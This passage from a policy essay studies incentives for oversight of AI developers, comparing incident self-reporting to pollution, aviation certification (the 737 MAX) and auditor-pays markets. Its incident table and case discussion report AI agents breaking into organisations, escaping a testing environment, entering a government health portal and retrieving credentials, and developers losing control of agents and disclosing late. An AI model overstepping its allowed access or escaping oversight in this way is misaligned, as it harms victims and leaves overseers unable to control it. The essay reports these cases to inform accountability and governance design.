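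$$p > \frac{D}{F + X}.$$

The reputational losses in this table are invented, to show how much each part of the formula matters.

| Loss if the company discloses | Loss if others expose it | Maximum fine | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $1 million | 91% |
| $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $30 million | $1 million | 32% |
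| $10 million | $30 million | $10 million | 25% |
| $0.5 million | $30 million | $1 million | 1.6% |

When the public punishes a cover-up no more than an honest admission, a company has little reason to admit anything. Tripling the loss from exposure does more to encourage admission than raising the fine tenfold. The last row is a confidential report, which does the company little harm unless it leaks. SB 53 takes this approach by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. The public gets only an annual summary with the names removed, beginning in 2027.

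The AI Act allows much larger fines on makers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. Using that figure in the first row of the table would lower the 91 percent to about 3 percent, but only if the Commission were willing to impose a fine near the maximum and the company believed it would.

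The formula also assumes that the company knows what it has done. A developer running millions of automated tests may not know, and SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. A developer that searches its records less thoroughly will have less to report. A higher penalty for late reporting could give developers even more reason not to search, unless the law also requires them to.

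### What happened when American firms reported their own violations

The best evidence on self-reporting comes from pollution control. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and fix it. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short examined whether such reports were a sign of real effort. They compared factories and other sites covered by the Clean Air Act that had disclosed violations with similar sites that hadn't.

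Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of good faith and shifted enforcement away from the sites that disclosed. Those sites then improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved. Matching them with similar sites can't rule out that they had better managers who would have cleaned up anyway. This hardly matters to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because disclosure identifies the better-run sites in either case.

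In these studies, self-reporting worked as an addition to inspection. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that sites were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if they were under heavy surveillance, and less likely if they had poor records.

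AI developers face no equivalent of the EPA's routine inspections. They also have fewer clear rules to report themselves for breaking, since no permit defines what an AI agent may do during a test in the way that a factory's permit limits its emissions.

### How developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

The cases below came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Where the exact date a company learned of an incident isn't known, the table gives the latest possible date.

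| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet in order to cite it | October 2025 | By September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI published it with a new reporting policy |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | Before September 2026 | Early September 2026 | Reuters reported it |
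| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic announced it, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public |
| An OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026, US time | By 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face reported the attack |

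The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could no longer keep the break-in itself secret. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which described the tests as misconfigured.

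In the clearest case of a company choosing silence, OpenAI officials knew about the wiki episode and decided not to disclose it, according to Reuters findings relayed in the Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been a reasonable judgement, but nobody outside the company could examine it until a journalist found the story. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

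The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. OpenAI had set an experimental model, never intended for release, to research public spending on medicines, and the model found a way into non-public files on a government statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had accessed several Australian government websites without authorisation. The company found these cases in a review begun after the Hugging Face attack, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that outside attention prompts disclosure.

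On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running the portal used for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the first access and this email. OpenAI didn't know about the access for up to 55 of those days, and then waited at least 29 more before sending the email. Better monitoring could shorten the time to discovery, but only a deadline for telling victims would shorten the wait that followed. The portal stayed online until 15 September, partly because staff checked the inbox only once a day.

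OpenAI's first report was also wrong on an important point. According to Information Age, the email said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A government briefing eight days later repeated this and rated the breach "low impact". OpenAI's public statement of 28 September, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI most likely learned more as it investigated. Even so, officials relied on a claim by the company responsible when they briefed a minister, while they were still checking their own logs.

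Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and, on 6 October, conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident. The government had its own reasons to keep quiet for a time. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the public's wait between the email and the announcement.

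### Which duties to report applied

None of these disclosures appears to have come from a legal duty to report. The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier version of the bill had broader categories, but amendments limited some of them to incidents that cause actual harm.

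The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. In the Medicare case the model got past the portal's defences, but nothing public suggests that it deceived OpenAI, so this category probably didn't apply. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because the agents escaped OpenAI's own testing environment. A lawyer could argue either way about whether they used deception and whether the test was designed to elicit it.

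Quite possibly no AI law anywhere required the developer of the Medicare model to tell anyone that the model had broken into a government health portal. Signatories of the European Code have between two and fifteen days to make an initial report of a serious incident, depending on the harm, but the underlying law applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and the Medicare model was for internal use only. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and the briefing to the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

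OpenAI has since filled part of this gap with a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September. Any employee can flag an incident, and senior safety staff then decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed deadline for complex cases.

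Cases that affect an outside organisation go on this slow track, according to Tom's Hardware. That would explain why the six reports OpenAI published with the policy left out the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the details of a security hole before the victim can close it, but the victim needs to hear about it as soon as possible. A contract or law should set a short deadline for privately warning the victim and a separate deadline for publication.

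OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no common standard for disclosing misalignment incidents. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. A customer who compares developers by their number of published incidents could therefore penalise the most forthcoming one.

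### What makes a self-report checkable

Raw records can help outsiders check what a developer reports. In the case of the Medicare files, the agency's security staff went through their own server logs to see whether the model had done only what OpenAI's email described. For most claims in a safety report, no such records exist outside the company. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but doesn't require it to keep logs of what its models did. A buyer or regulator can require the developer to keep those logs for a set period, along with a dated record of when staff first raised a concern.

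A fixed format makes it harder for developers to leave out unfavourable details. SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the date the developer discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from then. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, could add that date to the form. It would also help if reports stated how many test runs the developer searched. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, and without a frequency an insurer can't use them to set a premium. Even full reports have limits. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

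Employees can sometimes disclose what a developer's report leaves out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. In court, once an employee shows that reporting the problem contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

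These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a concealed break-in has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside assessor's staff aren't the developer's employees, so their contract should give them an equivalent right to report to the authorities.

Routine inspections would raise $p$ in the formula above, but SB 53 doesn't provide for them. An authority with legal powers can get developers to disclose more than they would voluntarily. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state's November lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had given the public.

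An inspector can check a developer's report without reading every test run. If a developer concealed 20 incidents among 1,000 runs, an inspector who picked 50 runs at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. A random sample is unlikely to catch incidents that are very rare, however, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. For a review of that size, the inspector would do better to test the developer's search method by planting known incidents in a copy of the logs and counting how many the review finds.

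## When the developer's own staff certify for the regulator

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees make official findings on the regulator's behalf. A regulator that only accepts the company's reports still makes any official finding itself. American aviation has relied on delegated certification for more than 50 years. How it can fail there is well documented, because several official inquiries followed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

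### How the FAA delegates

No American manufacturer can sell an aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The law lets the FAA delegate both kinds of certification to qualified outsiders, because the agency has too few engineers to do everything and a manufacturer's engineers know their product best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

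The fullest account of the American system is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for manufacturers, but each had a regular contact at the FAA who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The ODA authorises a whole company, and an experienced company can choose and manage the employees who make the compliance findings.

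Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, whom it paid and supervised. They dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA's engineers had to answer. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

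### How much of the work Boeing did

The FAA intended to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The House Transportation Committee took these figures from DOT OIG (2020), a timeline by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

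People often quote a higher figure, 96 percent, which a 2019 New York Times article attributed to an unnamed FAA official. It refers to the share of its own work that Boeing was certifying by 2018, so it doesn't describe the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017. The inspector general's similar figure for 2018, about 94 percent, covers four American manufacturers together.

These percentages count tasks without weighing them by risk. If the FAA had kept the 12 most dangerous tasks on the 737 MAX, delegating the other 79 might have done no harm. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the agency at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for the aircraft's new flight-control software, then delegated that too.

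The same team counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Of these, 24 were engineers, only six of them senior. There were more than 60 Boeing representatives for every FAA engineer. In 2015, the inspector general had found that FAA staff overseeing such programmes often caught minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of threats to critical systems.

### The software on the 737 MAX

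In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to Boeing's 737. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted the 737 with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was already high, extra thrust could now raise it further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

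MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. According to a House Transportation Committee (2020) fact sheet, this contradicted both established engineering principles and an FAA requirement. The full investigation traced how much of the software's development reached the agency:

| When | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
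|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a representative approves | At most, the description meant for outsiders |
| 2015 | Engineers and a representative question the reliance on one sensor | Nothing |
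| 30 March 2016 | Programme leaders approve a more powerful MCAS; hours later, Boeing asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA's test pilots learn of the redesign, but the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing do not |
| June 2016 | A representative asks whether pilots can counteract repeated activations | Nothing |
| 2017 | A representative knows that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors doesn't work on most of the fleet | Nothing |

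The clearest evidence of motive is a 2013 internal email, in which a Boeing employee warned that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer later told the House Transportation Committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same email limited the name to internal use.

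The FAA office that agreed to the change in the pilots' manual did not know that the software had just become more powerful. Boeing also failed to update the certification plans it had filed with the office overseeing the company. But the FAA's own test pilots knew about the redesign and didn't tell colleagues elsewhere in the agency, so delegation doesn't explain the whole failure.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit told them which switches would cut power to the moving tail, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing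 157 people.

Boeing's representatives had no specific duty to pass on their own or their colleagues' concerns. When one of them questioned the repeated activations, Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that no requirement had really been violated. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether each step had taken place might well have passed the aircraft.

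### When managers overruled engineers

FAA engineers also objected to Boeing designs they did know about, and were sometimes overruled. None of the three disputes the House Transportation Committee describes in most detail concerned MCAS.

- On the 737 MAX, engineers feared that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. At least six refused to agree to the FAA's proposed way of showing that the design complied. A review panel and the board that convened it took their side, but FAA managers certified the design against the advice of at least 18 of the agency's own officials.
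- On the 787 Dreamliner, an FAA engineer proposed a steel box around the lithium batteries. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided that the batteries could do without one. After two incidents of fire or smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and required a steel box.
- In 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the removal of copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later. The company had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and one FAA official thought that it had done so to make refusal too expensive.

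Managers are entitled to overrule engineers, who can be too cautious. The battery case is the strongest of the three because the fires showed the engineer had been right. The committee concedes that such formal disagreements are fairly rare. It doesn't report how many times managers backed their engineers against Boeing, and a fair estimate of bias would require that number.

Surveys suggest that the pressure went beyond these disputes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about consequences if they reported it. The second figure is often cited incorrectly as the share who feared consequences for raising safety concerns. The difference matters because someone may feel free to report a faulty part but not to report the manager who told them to ignore it.

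In the FAA's own safety survey, 56 percent of respondents in its certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed across the FAA's safety organisation responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to do so. However, 69 percent of the respondents felt comfortable reporting safety concerns.

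The House Transportation Committee attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during the aircraft's recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 2013 email is unusually good evidence of intent, but it is clearer evidence that Boeing withheld information than that the FAA favoured Boeing. The reversals by FAA managers are better evidence of favouritism.

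### The 2020 act and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each new representative whom a company selects.
- Representatives can speak directly to FAA staff, and the FAA assigns them advisers of its own.
- A manager who interferes with a representative's work can face a civil penalty.
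- A manufacturer must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last two address the history of MCAS almost point by point. It was less clear whether the FAA could use its new powers well. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported the inspector general's conclusion that much work remained. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that made interference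 harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

A month earlier, a panel that filled an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and that no one had recorded the removal. The board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

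In 2019 the FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so this aircraft had passed a final check by the government rather than by Boeing's representatives. That check couldn't reveal bolts missing behind a wall panel when the factory's records showed no work there. Moving certification from a company to a government official does little if the official relies on the company's records.

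### Where delegation to Boeing stands in 2026

Boeing has since regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates. In its announcement of the decision, the FAA (2026) says it had also stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026), Boeing began issuing some certificates again on 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been able to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

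Boeing's staff and the FAA inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, much as the bank supervisors took turns examining the same banks. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, the FAA could have seen fewer defects recorded in Boeing's weeks. The FAA reported comparable findings over eight months, which is decent evidence that Boeing's staff were not more lenient. But the FAA's announcement gave no numbers, and Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing them. The trial also tested only the inspection of finished aircraft, so it can't show whether Boeing's representatives would now tell the FAA about a dangerous design.

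### The case for delegation

The FAA's main defence is the safety record. In 2019 the agency's acting head pointed out that American airlines had had a single death in ten years and 90 million flights. This is strong evidence that American aviation as a whole was safe, but weaker evidence that the ODA works. The figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Many of the aircraft American airlines flew in that decade also had designs the FAA certified before the ODA took full effect in 2009.

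The argument from expertise is harder to answer. If the FAA did all the work itself, it would have to hire engineers from the companies it oversees or make decisions with less knowledge. More government involvement is not always better, either. After the crashes, a committee appointed by the transport secretary asked experts whether the 737 MAX would have been safer if it had been certified as a new aircraft instead of a version of the old one, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet more recent safety rules.

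By the time of the 737 MAX, the FAA had changed how it delegated. It no longer appointed the people who acted for it, and their regular contact was with Boeing's managers instead of FAA engineers. The intended limit on delegation had also lapsed, since the FAA delegated the safety documents for a new and critical system to Boeing. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the aircraft, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that later spot checks were unlikely to find unsafe features.

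Penalties were also small. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it broke the agreement. It made more than $80 billion in gross profit from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations occurred. Removing a bad representative could also take years. In one case the FAA began to worry about an engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until 2001.

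### Developers' safety staff as certifiers

Under most frontier developers' safety frameworks, the company's own staff judge whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. The White House Accord also relies partly on internal teams. These employees resemble Boeing's representatives, but with fewer safeguards. A Boeing representative had a formal duty to the FAA, which could eventually remove them. An AI developer's safety staff answer to their employer, and the company can release a model without any regulator accepting their judgement.

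A legislature could give such staff official status and copy the 2020 act. A regulator would approve each of them, and they could speak to the regulator without a manager's permission. The developer would need the regulator's consent to dismiss them or cut their pay. This would improve on the present arrangement, but the 737 MAX case suggests further terms.

The regulator should decide whether a changed model counts as new. Suppose a developer's staff test a model's hacking ability and find it below the threshold. A month later, the developer lets the model run programs unattended for days. If the developer can call this an update to a tested model, nobody has to repeat the test. Describing MCAS as an addition to an older system reduced the scrutiny it received in the same way. The rules should list the changes that require a new judgement, and the regulator should settle disputed cases.

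Staff should also have to report any result that contradicts an important assumption, even if nobody has broken a rule. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS quickly, and kept quiet about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds. A developer might similarly assume that an employee watching an AI agent will stop it within a minute. If a trial shows that the employee takes an hour, the regulator needs to know, whether or not the safety framework mentions reaction times.

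A written record of dissent would also help. Congress could reconstruct the rudder-cable dispute because FAA engineers had formally refused to agree. An AI developer could let its safety staff record their disagreement with a threshold decision and send the record to the regulator along with the decision.

The FAA's trial of alternate weeks could work for AI with one change. Two models may differ too much for a fair comparison, so a government institute and the developer's staff should test the same model separately, and neither should see the other's result until both have finished. The institute would need engineers who can run the tests. A legislature that won't pay for them would do better to leave the company's judgement as a self-report, because an official title would encourage buyers and insurers to trust it more without making it more reliable.

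### Where the comparison with aviation fails

AI mostly lacks the agreed standards that aviation has. FAA rules set out what a manufacturer has to demonstrate about engines, controls and warnings, so an FAA engineer could cite the rule that a rudder cable didn't meet. An AI developer's employee often has to judge a model against a threshold that the same company wrote. If a regulator delegated that judgement to the employee, the company would choose the standard as well as run the test.

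A certified aircraft design also stays largely the same for years, and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes, so an official finding stays valid much longer than it would for an AI model. The gap in expertise between regulator and developer is probably wider in AI too, because the FAA has certified aircraft for decades while government AI institutes are only a few years old. That makes delegation more tempting for an AI regulator and harder to supervise.

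When an aircraft crashes, investigators who work for neither the manufacturer nor the airline recover the flight data and publish what they find. In their report on Lion Air, Indonesian investigators traced the faulty sensor to a repair shop in Florida. No comparable body has a standing duty to investigate AI incidents. If a developer's staff wrongly decide that a model is below a threshold, any resulting harm may be hard to trace to the model, and the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. Aviation inquiries exposed the failures of delegation only after 346 deaths, and an AI regulator that delegated certification today could not rely on an accident to reveal similar failures.

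## What happens when the audited company picks and pays the auditor

Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their salaries. An outside auditor has other clients, but the audited company usually still selects the auditor, pays its fees and can hire a different one next time. Under this arrangement, called auditee-pays, companies buy financial audits, borrowers buy credit ratings and motorists buy emissions tests. Research on all three suggests that the arrangement often, but not always, makes auditors more lenient.

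### Future fees against a damaged reputation

The standard analysis comes from accounting. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Dependence on the client mainly makes an auditor less likely to report problems, but an auditor who would rather not report a problem can also look less hard for one.

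An auditor that has worked for a client knows its books, and the client would have to pay a new auditor to learn them. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than the work costs, and it loses that profit if the client leaves. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, explain that this gives the auditor an incentive to report favourably. But an auditor that signs a false clean report also risks losing its profits from every other client if someone exposes the report. Large audit firms have more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo concluded that they should be more independent than small ones.

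Let $V$ be the profit an auditor expects from each client over the coming years, and $a$ the amount by which an adverse report raises the chance that the client leaves. Let $q$ be the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, $n$ the number of other clients, and $s$ the share of them who would then leave. An adverse report costs the auditor $aV$ on average, and a false clean report costs $qsnV$. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly when

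$$aV < qsnV, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{a}{sn}.$$

Suppose each client brings in a profit of $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in total. An adverse report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, so it costs the auditor $4 million on average. A quarter of the auditor's 20 other clients would leave after a scandal, which would cost it $50 million. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, a false clean report costs $5 million on average, which is $1 million more than an honest adverse report. The table shows the results for different numbers of clients and chances of exposure.

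| Other clients | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure | Average cost of a false clean report | Average cost of an adverse report | Cheaper for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $4 million | Adverse report |
| 20 | $50 million | 2% | $1 million | $4 million | False clean report |
| 100 | $250 million | 2% | $5 million | $4 million | Adverse report |
| 4 | $10 million | 10% | $1 million | $4 million | False clean report |
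| 4 | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | $4 million | Adverse report |
| 1 | $2.5 million | 100% | $2.5 million | $4 million | False clean report |

An auditor with 20 other clients earns more by being honest if the chance of exposure is above 8 percent. With four other clients, the chance has to be above 40 percent. With only one, the auditor never earns more by being honest, even if exposure is certain. The value of a client, $V$, cancels out of the formula, so raising every client's fees by the same proportion wouldn't make the auditor more honest.

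The formula leaves out fines and lawsuits, which would make cheating more expensive, and professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest when money alone would not. It is more useful for comparing the pressure on two auditors than for predicting what either will write.

### What it costs to keep an overseer honest

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole asked what a legislature would have to pay an overseer to make it resist a company's favours. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), they modelled an agency that sometimes finds evidence that would reduce a company's profits. The agency can hide this evidence but can't forge it. Let $\Delta$ be what the company gains if the agency hides the evidence. Favours such as future jobs are an inefficient way to pay someone, so a benefit that the agency values at $1 costs the company $1 + \lambda$ dollars. To prevent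 collusion, the legislature must reward the agency for disclosing the evidence by at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose hiding a finding saves an AI developer $100 million by avoiding a release delay, and the developer must spend $2 to give the auditor $1 of benefit. The auditor's reward for disclosing the finding would have to be $50 million, which no government is likely to pay. A cheaper option is to make favours harder to deliver. If a ban on consulting contracts and job offers forced the developer to spend $20 for each $1 of benefit, the necessary reward would fall to $5 million. Laffont and Tirole also showed that a legislature can do better by changing the regulation so that the company gains less from concealment.

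Paying auditors for what they find also has a drawback. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which good auditing costs more than it earns, bad auditing detects nothing, and AI companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to cut corners. If the government mainly rewards auditors for catching unsafe behaviour, good auditors deter it, run out of violations to catch and lose the income that paid for their work. Bova et al. recommend that the government always reward auditors unless it finds they missed something they should have caught. The government would need enough expertise to discover those misses, and the recommendation comes from a mathematical model, not from experience with real auditors.

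### Bond ratings after borrowers began to pay

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. American agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the borrowers that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two leading agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

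In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to test the effect of payment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

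The increase in S&P's ratings averaged about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a saving Jiang and colleagues valued at $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because their credit quality was lower and their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

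This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but higher ratings aren't necessarily worse ones. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switches and found that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default, possibly because borrowers who pay for a rating also share more information. Better information could explain why ratings rose for weaker bonds, about which investors knew less, but it less naturally explains why they rose for bonds with higher expected fees. The agencies may have both learned more from borrowers and given them the benefit of the doubt.

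Making investors pay doesn't remove bias either, because investors have positions to protect. A fund that already owns a bond, for example, would like it to be rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a study in which participants' ratings shifted according to the paying client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that borrowers shop among agencies for the highest rating, but argues that ratings wouldn't become more accurate if regulators only stopped borrowers from choosing and paying the agencies.

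Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) tested whether competition improves ratings, since an agency with careless ratings could lose business to a better one. The study used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which gained market share faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more, Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings, which corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and predicted default less well. Fitch may have grown for reasons connected with the industries themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same bond before and after a switch. But the loss of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition made the agencies more careful.

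The pressure did more damage in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into layers, with the safest layer paid first. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) and found that a leading rating agency often made the top-rated layer larger than its own main model supported. The adjustments tended to be biggest where the model allowed only a small top layer, and CDOs with bigger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the agency's analysts had been correcting faults in the model, the CDOs they adjusted most shouldn't have done worse.

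### Garages that compete to pass cars

Competition can make testers more lenient when the paying customer has no use for an accurate result, as vehicle emissions tests show. In New York State, motorists chose which private garage tested their car. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

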